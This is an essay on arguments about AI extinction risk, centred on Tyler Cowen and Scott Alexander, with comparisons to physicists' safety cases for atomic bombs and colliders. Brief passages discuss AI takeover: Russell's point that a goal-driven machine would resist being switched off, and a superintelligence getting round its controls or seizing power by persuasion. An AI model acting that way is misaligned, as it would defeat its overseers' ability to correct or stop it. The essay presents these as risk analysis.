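He therefore answers predictions of AI catastrophe with "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific future, including catastrophe, as a "distant possibility". He doesn't want to argue with the worriers step by step. He says people become more pessimistic the longer they reason about AI from a blank slate, because describing how everyone might die is much easier than describing how millions of people would adapt to a new technology.

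Cowen thinks "we should take the plunge" with AI. He expects readers to ask whether they should board a plane without knowing if it can land, and he replies that there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose instead. In his view, the current period of stability is ending with or without AI, partly because American dominance is under strain. A country that turns AI down will face upheaval anyway and may get nothing in return, while accepting it brings cheap intelligence, possible help with other existential risks, and perhaps a longer period of American leadership. He sees no prospect of an international agreement to slow down, since governments can't even revive the World Trade Organization, and he doesn't want to wait for a Chinese version of the technology.

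Tyler Cowen supports safety research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and has paid for some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

Cowen may well be right about long arguments. On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel similarly noticed that people concerned with existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. But this could happen even if nobody were biased. Astronomers can track large asteroids and work out that an impact is unlikely, so people worry about them less. A danger that nobody can analyse remains a concern because nobody has been able to show that it is unlikely.

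He says people grow pessimistic because it is easier to destroy than to create. If that is true of the world as well as of stories, a technology that makes people much more capable will help those who want to destroy most, and some of the pessimism is accurate.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is the step from "we have literally no idea how it could go" to "it'll be fine". He thinks people made the same mistake for years about human-level AI, assuming it was far off because they had no idea when it would arrive.

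This summary is a little unfair to Cowen, who expects a great many bad disruptions. But he also writes that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, which is a forecast of the kind he says nobody is good at making, about the long-term effects of a radical technology.

Alexander's counterexample is an alien starship, a hundred miles long, that astronomers have spotted heading for Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was about to happen, and nobody would conclude that it was safe. (Omaar's aliens, whom governments can reasonably ignore, have shown no sign of coming.)

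The starship is a good reply to anyone who infers safety from ignorance. It is a weaker argument for worrying about AI, because a ship that has crossed interstellar space clearly belongs to someone more powerful than humanity, and critics dispute that AI will ever be that powerful. The example also doesn't test Cowen's advice to go ahead, because the ship is coming whatever people do, whereas people have to decide whether to build AI and could lose benefits such as new medicines by refusing.

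Alexander says he would normally strengthen an opponent's argument before attacking it, but had trouble finding a strong version of this one. He tries three versions: that things hardly ever kill humanity, that extinction is only one possibility among many, and that nobody has proved the danger.

### Inventions and successor species

If very few things have ever come close to killing humanity, someone who says that AI will do it needs a strong argument, and under deep uncertainty nobody has one. Alexander objects that this depends on the reference class. One could say that people have made a hundred major inventions since agriculture began and none of them killed everyone, which gives a rate of about 0%. But he says that a species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and that the new species wiped out the old one each time,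 which gives a rate of about 100%. People on LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and advise against playing because nobody can win.

The record of past inventions is weaker evidence than it looks. If every major invention had a 3% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving a hundred of them would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. So a clean record makes rates well above 3% hard to believe, but it can't distinguish 1% from zero. The warnings about superintelligence are also mostly about machines that pursue goals, which ploughs and printing presses don't do.

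The successor species are a worse guide. *Homo habilis* did not design *Homo erectus*, and a species that slowly evolves into another one disappears without anybody killing it. Alexander's summary also oversimplifies what happened when two human species met, because the Neanderthals died out but many living people carry some of their DNA. Chimpanzees are less intelligent than people and still exist, but that offers little reassurance because their survival depends largely on what people do.

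Alexander doesn't need the class to be a good one, because he is only showing that the choice of class decides the answer. Someone who gives successor species one-tenth of the weight and inventions the rest will put the danger at 10%, and someone who weights them equally will put it at 50%. The estimate is just the weight given to successor species. To defend that weight, they have to say whether a superintelligence would be more like a tool or a rival, which is the step-by-step argument Cowen wanted to avoid.

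Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published a year later, gives more weight to past inventions. He accepts that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that this alone should give people a low starting estimate for AI. But he adds that AI is probably more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts, so nobody can get the answer just by counting technologies. His own estimate of the chance of extinction had meanwhile fallen from 33% to 20%.

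### Counting scenarios

Perhaps Cowen means that AI could turn out in many ways, and extinction is only one of them. Alexander applies this reasoning to his starship example. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or uranium buyers, or the ship might be empty. Someone who lists a hundred possibilities and treats them as equally likely can give extinction 1%, and someone who lists more than two hundred can get it below 0.5%.

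This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes deserve equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. It works for dice because the faces are alike. For the starship, the probabilities depend on how someone lists the outcomes. Suppose the list has six: the aliens study people, trade with them, convert them, settle on Venus, turn out to be long dead, or kill everyone. Each gets 1/6. If "study people" is split into studying them from orbit and studying them on the ground, there are seven outcomes, and each gets 1/7. The chance that the aliens kill everyone falls from 1/6 to 1/7, and the chance that they study people rises from 1/6 to 2/7, although nobody has learned anything about the aliens. Splitting "kill everyone" instead would raise its chance to 2/7.

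| How the list is written | Outcomes | Chance that the aliens kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | 6 | 1/6, or 17% |
| "Study" split into orbit and ground | 7 | 1/7, or 14% |
| "Kill" split into disease, bombardment and accident | 8 | 3/8, or 38% |

Alexander makes the same complaint by asking whether aliens whose religion requires them to hand out gingerbread cookies once every 555 galactic years count as one scenario, in the way that "they want to study us" does.

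Cowen comes close to counting scenarios when he says that AI catastrophe is a distant possibility, like every other future. Any detailed story of how AI kills everyone is very unlikely, but many different stories end in extinction, and their small chances add up. Under radical agnosticism, every detailed happy future is also unlikely, including the one in which AI prolongs American leadership.

### No proof, and the 50% rule

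Some people treat a claim as false until somebody proves it. Alexander gives the example of the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors found no studies of whether the new virus could spread between people and announced that there was no evidence it could. They had no evidence against it either, and the virus did turn out to spread between people. He accepts that a lack of evidence sometimes justifies a low estimate. For example, an untested drug probably doesn't cure cancer, because most things don't.

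Cowen calls the danger a "distant possibility", and Alexander fairly complains that this could mean 1% or 33%. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. If 10% counts as distant, Cowen and those researchers may not disagree about the odds.

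Alexander then proposes a rule: someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as the nonsense example "are bloxors greeblic?", should give it a probability of 50%. Under this rule, anyone who gives a different number must know something about the statement and should say what they know.

The 50% rule is the principle of indifference applied to a list of two, and it fails in the same way as counting scenarios. For example, three claims about the year 2100 might be that AI will have killed everyone, that people will be living in luxury thanks to AI, and that people will be living much as they do now. At most one of these can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Yet a person who knows nothing about any of them would have to give each one 50%, which makes 150%. Alexander could answer that someone who knows the claims exclude one another isn't totally ignorant.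 But then that person has to lower the numbers, perhaps to a third each, or a quarter each after adding "something else", and is back to counting scenarios.

In the later essay, Alexander defends the rule by arguing that the chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose results somebody has sorted into two bins and arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". He is right about all three, because in each case the two labels are interchangeable as far as anyone knows. That reason doesn't apply to AI, because "destroys the world" is not an arbitrary label for one of its possible outcomes. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode about the essay, calls the rule insane.

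Alexander's argument doesn't depend on what probability a totally ignorant person should start from. He has never said that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50%, and he thinks people who find that number absurd do so because they know quite a lot, such as how rarely the world ends. He mainly demands that Cowen give reasons for a low estimate, which is reasonable because a low estimate needs reasons as much as any other.

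### Intervals instead of single numbers

Some philosophers and statisticians avoid the problem by using imprecise probability, which represents a person's opinion as a set of probabilities instead of a single number. They can often summarise the set by its lowest and highest members. For example, someone might put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 0.1% and 30%. This means that their evidence rules out numbers outside that range and doesn't favour any number inside it. It doesn't mean that 15% is their best guess, or that every number in the range is equally likely.

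A completely ignorant person can then give each of the three claims about 2100 an interval from 0% to 100% without contradiction. Any particular assignment of numbers within those intervals still has to add up properly, but the intervals themselves don't have to. Splitting one outcome into two also doesn't change the intervals for the others.

Intervals can also show how much the speaker knows, which a single number doesn't. A fair coin gets exactly 50%, while a coin with an unknown bias might get 10% to 90%. Alexander doesn't think a probability has to convey this. He would say "no" both to whether vaccines cause autism and to whether drinking monkey blood does, although he has dozens of excellent studies about vaccines and none about monkey blood. Anyone who wants to know how good his evidence is can ask. That is fine for conversation, but new evidence should also affect the two coin estimates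 differently. After ten heads in a row, the chance that the fair coin lands heads is still 50%, but most people would expect heads from the other coin.

"Between 0.1% and 30%" is probably a better expression of radical agnosticism than "distant possibility". It admits ignorance without implying that the danger is zero, and it also excludes near-certain doom. But someone has to justify the ends of the interval, including why it starts at 0.1% and not 0.01%. An interval from 0% to 100% needs no justification, but a person who starts with it can never learn anything from evidence. Suppose they find evidence that is a hundred times more likely if AI will cause a catastrophe than if it won't. That raises a probability of one in a billion to about one in ten million, but the interval also contains far smaller probabilities, so its lower end stays practically at zero.

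An interval also doesn't settle what to do. Suppose the measure that removes a hundredth of the risk of extinction is now a pause in AI development, which would cause a million deaths by delaying new medicines. The pause would save an expected 24 million lives if the risk is 30%, but only 80,000 if it is 0.1%. The expected number of lives saved exceeds the million deaths only if the risk is above 1.25%, and the interval includes numbers on both sides of that threshold. People who don't know the odds need some further rule for choosing, and cautious and bold people favour different rules.

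### Was standing still ever an option?

Alexander quotes long stretches of Cowen's essay in his reply, but he neither quotes nor answers what is probably Cowen's best point, the one about the plane and the end of stasis. He comes closest in a closing joke that modern America is superb at strangling innovation and at last has a problem that only obstructionists and overactive regulators can solve. The joke suggests he thinks people could stop AI, but he doesn't argue for that.

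Uncertainty about a world with advanced AI is no reason to reject the technology if a world without it is just as uncertain. Similarly, a patient deciding whether to have an operation or leave an illness untreated gets little help from hearing that the operation is risky.

But for the patient, a lot depends on how deadly the illness is. If we refused AI, the world might have more wars and poverty, and we might lose chances to prevent other disasters. People have recovered from many wars and much poverty, but they could not recover from extinction. Cowen would have to show that refusing AI is comparably dangerous, and he hardly tries to in his essay.

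Cowen also considers only two choices, boarding the plane and pretending that nobody ever has to fly. A passenger who must fly eventually can still let the mechanics inspect the plane first. Cowen funds alignment research, so he does want the mechanics to inspect it, but he doesn't want to delay the flight for them.

His reason is that other countries won't wait. He argued again in The Free Press in March 2026 that a government might be tempted to slow AI down but its enemies would not. Later that year, he wrote there, a friend asked him what could stop or significantly slow AI, and he replied, "Not much." He also saw a clear path for further progress. He may be right, but these are medium-term predictions about a radical technology and the politics around it, which he had said nobody is good at making. The benefits he lists in the essay are predictions of the same kind. Without any of these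 predictions, he would be left with the argument from the good record of past inventions, which Alexander did answer.

### Later exchanges

In April 2023, Cowen asked on Marginal Revolution for a refereed paper in a leading science journal with a formal model showing that the risk from AGI is fairly high. He had asked GPT-4 and several people who ought to know, and none could name one. If the chance of catastrophe is 99%, 80%, or even 30%, he wrote, somebody should be able to model how the pieces fit together. He named Alexander among the people who had never pointed to such a paper, but added that its absence didn't prove them wrong. Around the same time, he argued on the podcast EconTalk that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state to reduce a risk that is far from certain, according to the episode description he reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast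 on AI risk*.

Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, replied in the comments. He agreed that researchers should have written more formal papers, and knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk. But he doubted that a formal model would help much. He wanted to establish the danger as a credible scientific hypothesis, and thought most people who found it credible would prioritize investigating it, whether they considered it 10% or 90% likely.

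Cowen's demand for a model is reasonable when people claim a probability of 80% or 99%. It is less reasonable when they warn only that the danger is likely enough to investigate. The demand is also hard to reconcile with his agnosticism. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, a model can't predict them either, and people can't learn anything from the lack of one. If a good model could change his mind, the subject isn't beyond argument, and he has less reason to avoid arguing about the details.

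In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), also on Marginal Revolution, Cowen tells people who worry about AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that pay out if share prices fall below a set level. The journalist Tom Chivers had said this would be pointless because he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with some chance that it would kill everyone. Cowen answered that many of the bad scenarios involve smaller catastrophes first, so there would be time to collect. He suspects that the people who worry don't buy puts because, deep down, they know it won't be that bad.

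Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, points out that the worriers' view is mostly good news for investors. They expect AI to become enormously powerful, and they advised him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Puts are worthless if AI brings a boom, and nobody collects on them if it kills everyone without much warning. They pay only if a crash comes first and leaves people alive to spend the money. Someone who expects that kind of slow disaster should probably take Cowen's advice. For everyone else, not owning puts reveals very little, and even a sincere bet wouldn't show that the bettor was right.

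Gowers is as unsure as Cowen recommends, and concludes from this that as many people as possible should think seriously about the danger, because the stakes are so high. He found that the objections he used to rely on had well-known answers, and that he had been avoiding the subject partly because he feared the moral responsibilities it might bring. His avoidance is some evidence against Cowen's picture of people who talk themselves into worrying, since it shows that people can also keep themselves from worrying by not thinking about the danger.

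Alexander had a similar dispute with Steven Pinker in the autumn of 2026. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, which makes it likelier than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Robbins (2026), in the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker calling such estimates "moods with decimal points". Robbins also thinks the two men agree about more than they admit, because both hold that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

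## What it takes to show that a catastrophe will not happen

Alexander's main complaint about Cowen was that a low estimate of a danger needs reasons. Physicists have twice had to find such reasons for something that might have ended the world. In the 1940s they wondered whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the air, and before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, others wondered whether it would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The physicists' arguments are about as strong as arguments for safety get, so they are a useful standard for judging claims that AI is safe.

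### Setting fire to the air

In 1942, when a few physicists met at Berkeley to plan atomic bombs, Edward Teller asked what an explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If a bomb heated the air enough to start this reaction, the energy released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, crossed the country by train to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton.

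In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, another member of the group and an authority on nuclear fusion. Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could react in this way and found it "just incredibly unlikely". At the first bomb test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, but Bethe was worried only that the bomb wouldn't go off.

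Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in a secret report the following year. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that a nuclear fire can spread through the air only if the reactions produce energy faster than the hot air loses it. Electrons in the hot air give off X-rays, which carry energy away because the atmosphere is transparent to them. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and found that the air always loses energy faster than it gains it. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor.

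Nobody had measured one important number, how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei. In one version they assumed that slow nuclei react as readily as fast ones, although slow nuclei mostly repel each other. This exaggerates the danger, so if the air doesn't burn even then, an error in the estimate probably doesn't matter. But the safety factor shrank as the temperature rose. They ruled out the highest temperatures only for bombs not much larger than those then under consideration, and Teller was already hoping to build much larger ones.

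The Nuclear Secrecy Blog quotes the less familiar end of the report, where Konopinski, Marvin and Teller granted a "distant possibility" that some more complicated kind of burning could keep itself going and called further work "highly desirable". In the early 1950s, a team at Oak Ridge used a new accelerator to measure the reaction and found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979, two scientists at Livermore calculated that burning the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the water contains and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times that of the largest ever tested.

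The best-known estimate of the risk didn't come from any of these calculations. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. (Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.) Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the 1946 report from which to derive a probability. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

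Compton apparently never corrected Buck, so the number may at least show what risk Compton thought acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all has an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting anyone born later.

Bethe disliked giving any probability of ignition. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in the 1970s, though he had earlier called the concern "very well taken" in a public article (Bethe 1946). He was right that the calculation doesn't yield a small probability, because if it is correct, the air can't burn. But the calculation might have contained a mistake, and the probability of that was higher in July 1945 than after the measurements at Oak Ridge. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then relying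 on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

### Black holes at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. According to some speculative theories in which space has extra dimensions, these collisions could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate at once, by a process that Stephen Hawking predicted but nobody has seen in a black hole. If they didn't evaporate, one might settle inside the Earth and grow.

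CERN, which runs the collider, replied that such collisions have long occurred in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, some with more energy than the collider can produce. CERN's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, by a committee that checked the safety review, puts the number of such collisions at about 100,000 times what the collider will produce in its lifetime.

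This comparison has a gap. When a cosmic ray hits an atom nearly at rest, whatever the collision makes keeps moving at enormous speed and may leave the Earth before doing any harm, but two beams that collide head-on can make something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, closed the gap by assuming, one after another, that the usual reassurances were false.

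1. Microscopic black holes should evaporate almost instantly. Besides Hawking's calculation, quantum theory implies that anything that can decay will decay, and nothing is known that would stop them.
2. Suppose they don't evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge, and the Earth would stop even a fast charged black hole. Cosmic rays would then have filled the Earth with them already, so they must be harmless. A dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge, but it would do so by a process based on much the same physics as the evaporation that has supposedly failed.
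3. Suppose they lose their charge anyway. Giddings and Mangano then calculated how fast they would grow, assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in white dwarfs, dense burnt-out stars that can stop even fast, uncharged black holes.

The last calculation depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions change gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to grow to a dangerous size than the solar system will last. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would long ago have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so every distance falls in at least one of them.

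Giddings and Mangano concluded that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's committee agreed, but noted that the white dwarf argument would need more work before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders.

An earlier safety case, for a collider at Brookhaven in New York, went less well. The worry was about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touch into more of the same. According to Kent, the first version of one review put an upper limit of about one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth, which the reviewers said left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the comment after Kent objected. A second team put the limit at one in 50 million for a ten-year run, and said that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But 500 million years is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried a risk of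 one in 50 million, destruction would be more likely than not.

Kent noted that a limit on the risk isn't an estimate of it. The limit means only that if the danger were any larger, astronomers should have noticed dead moons or exploding stars. The true risk could be zero, and Kent didn't claim that the collider was dangerous. The complaint was that physicists who were experts on strangelets had thought very little about how small a risk to the whole world must be to be acceptable. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* gives a likely reason. Scientists usually ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, which is sensible in everyday research but not when the idea is that an experiment will kill everyone.

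### The chance that the argument is wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. People make mistakes far more often than that, even when they are very careful. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound, but anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs the probability of a catastrophe, full stop. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

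P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first term covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second covers the case in which it is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very good, and a reader thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the reader would put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, to the reader's estimate of the risk. This is 10,000 times the report's figure and makes up almost all of the reader's estimate, which would barely change if the experts refined their calculation and got one in a trillion.

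A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals in a large biomedical database would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know that lives depend on their arithmetic. One of the strangelet calculations had around thirty steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 3 in 1,000.

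The Brookhaven safety argument had a flaw. The physicists had counted the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They repaired the argument with evidence about when planets form, and still put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

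Something can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, so the risk depends heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. This chance is also the hardest part to estimate. Ord and colleagues calculated that if people would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume a number that low without further argument, and wanted more analysis before the collider started.

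This seems too pessimistic about the collider. Most flaws in a safety argument would not overturn its conclusion, and the one at Brookhaven did not. For the Earth to be in danger, space would need extra dimensions of a peculiar kind, Hawking would have to be wrong about evaporation, and the black holes would have to lose their charge even though they did not evaporate. Ord and colleagues themselves praise Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments, because a reader who finds a flaw in one can still rely on the others.

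Some critics say that the formula might forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can be perfectly sure that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without any mechanism by which a pencil could do this, *not* dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel. Someone might also object that uncertainty could make the true risk lower instead of higher, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too low by far more than it can be too high.

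The formula therefore can't by itself give people a reason to fear something. It moves their estimate of the danger toward what they would have believed without the safety argument, in proportion to their doubts about that argument. If they would have thought the danger absurd anyway, as with the pencil, a flaw in the argument changes their estimate little.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the underlying physics but had left the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model. Lithium-7 supplied most of the energy.

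These were experts from the laboratory that had shown the air wouldn't burn, working on a serious problem in a mature science, and they knew that a mistake could kill people. But the Castle Bravo designers' calculation left less room for error than the earlier one, because they wanted the most likely yield and any large error was bound to show. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted to know only whether the air could burn under pessimistic assumptions, so they could get a number badly wrong and still reach the right answer.

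But pessimistic assumptions protect only against errors in what people have thought of. Nobody can assume too high a rate for a reaction that isn't in the model, which is presumably why the 1946 report ended by mentioning other kinds of burning.

### What people say about AI

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, applies this reasoning to people who dismiss the danger from AI. Price, a philosopher who helped run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The case for ignoring the danger must therefore meet a higher standard than the case for investigating it. Price mainly criticises a *Nature* editorial that dismissed warnings about extinction as "fearmongering narratives". Price argues that the editors can't have known enough to meet that standard, since leading AI scientists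 disagreed with them.

Price counts about one serious accident per ten million commercial flights, and treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people might accept from an AI that could kill everyone. Imagine someone who has an argument that AI is safe, and who would otherwise put the chance of extinction at 3%, the median AI expert's estimate in the 2022 forecasting tournament. If the argument would reduce the risk to zero and they are 90% sure it is right, the remaining risk is 0.1 × 3%, or 0.3%. For the risk to fall to one in ten million, the chance that the argument is wrong could be no more than about 1 in 300,000.

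A sceptic can fairly object to the 3%, because someone who starts from a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe hardly needs an argument for safety. They do, however, need a reason for starting from that figure. Price's principle also applies more naturally to investigating a danger than to stopping a technology, since stopping has serious downsides too.

The best-known claims that AI is safe fall far short of what the physicists produced, and several are only claims that the danger is not close.

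Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* replies that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit in 2069, he argues, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Russell adds that people are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable, so a better comparison would be moving everyone to Mars without planning what they will breathe.

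In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter by asking Fellows of the main American AI society when people would achieve superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) answered.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | None |
| After 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| After more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

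Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and presented the survey result as showing that few experts consider AI a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that he hadn't asked the experts whether AI was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and he was one of the best-known people warning of the danger. Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticising, had asked leading researchers about the effects of human-level AI, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effects would be bad or catastrophic.

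In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still maintained that scientists should judge the risk by data and that his article had offered some. But he didn't explain how a predicted date for superintelligence could show that it would be safe. Only the quarter of respondents who answered "never" denied that superintelligence would arrive, and the survey didn't record their reasons.

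A stronger denial appeared the same year in the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) states that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". This denies that such robots are coming soon and, with a "probably", that they are possible at all. Russell complains that the report gave no argument or evidence for this, and asks what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms a human brain. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist on the report's panel, has written that human-level AI is of course possible in principle, but he thinks it is very far off and that people may not be clever enough to build it.

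Saying that superhuman machines are probably impossible does not rule out a catastrophe. If "probably" means 80%, there is still a 20% chance that such machines are possible, and the claim gives no reason to think they would be safe.

Yann LeCun, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, accepts that advanced AI may be built but denies that it would be dangerous, and he sounds very sure. Russell quotes his argument that there is "no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts", or other destructive emotions, unless people build them in. Russell replies that a machine needs no such instinct to preserve itself, because staying switched on is a useful subgoal for almost any task.

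Russell's argument is about machines that pursue a fixed goal with great persistence. LeCun may be right that people could build capable machines that don't work this way. But that would make humanity safe only if everyone who built a very capable machine built the right kind and knew that they had.

The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Calling the fears a hoax expresses certainty, but it is a claim about the honesty of the people giving the warning. Even if all of them were dishonest, that would not make AI any safer.

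### Two better arguments

The strongest reasons for doubting an AI catastrophe don't depend on superintelligence being impossible or far away. One is that even a very intelligent machine couldn't learn everything it needed to know about the world just by thinking. Much of that knowledge takes experiments, which need equipment and time and can go wrong. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed some of the cleverest people alive, but they couldn't deduce how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Somebody had to build an accelerator to find out, and that might have been necessary even if the scientists had been a thousand times cleverer.

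This is a good argument against stories in which a machine invents new physics within days. It is a weaker argument for safety. Having to run experiments would slow the machine down, but the delay would prevent a disaster only if people used the time to stop it. A machine could also learn a lot from published experiments, or persuade people to do new ones. And it might not need new science, since people throughout history have seized power using only persuasion, money and existing weapons.

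The other argument is that engineers build control into machines as they develop them. A car without brakes is a bad car, and a company that sells an AI nobody can control will lose its customers. Pinker has similarly argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will handle the serious risks. Commercial flying is an impressive example, since engineers have made it very safe despite the dangers of an airliner.

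However, engineers made it safe partly by studying crashes, and nobody could study an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. Engineers would need to make the first dangerous AI system safe, or to learn enough from weaker systems that fail in similar ways. Russell also objects that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what might go wrong, so it is odd to cite that culture as a reason for them to stop.

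Organisations with such a culture can also ignore it. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Price recounts how engineers at the company that supplied the seals had predicted this and spent hours the day before arguing against the launch. NASA officials were "appalled" by their advice, and the company's managers overruled them. NASA's management said it was aiming for a risk of one failure in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

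Someone could combine the two arguments as Giddings and Mangano did. A superintelligence would probably be too slow to overpower people, and if it weren't, its builders would probably have kept it under control. If each argument had a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the failures were independent, both would fail one time in a hundred. But they probably aren't independent. A machine clever enough to get round the need for slow experiments is also more likely to get round its controls, so both arguments could fail if it were more capable than expected. White dwarfs don't pose this problem, and they have been exposed to cosmic rays for a billion years, while no similar record exists for superintelligence.

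### Rutherford and Szilard

People who distrust claims of safety often cite Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his time, who on 11 September 1933 described the idea of getting energy out of atoms as "moonshine". According to Dafoe and Russell, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom and releases more neutrons to split others, less than 24 hours later. Dafoe and Russell conclude that it is better to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it.

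The story shows that a leading expert can be wrong about what is possible in their own field. It is weak evidence that today's experts are wrong, because people remember such stories for being unusual. They rarely tell stories about the physicists who correctly dismissed perpetual motion machines. Bethe was also right when he called the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere "absolute nonsense". To learn how much to trust a confident dismissal, someone would have to collect all of them, including the forgotten ones, and count how many were right.

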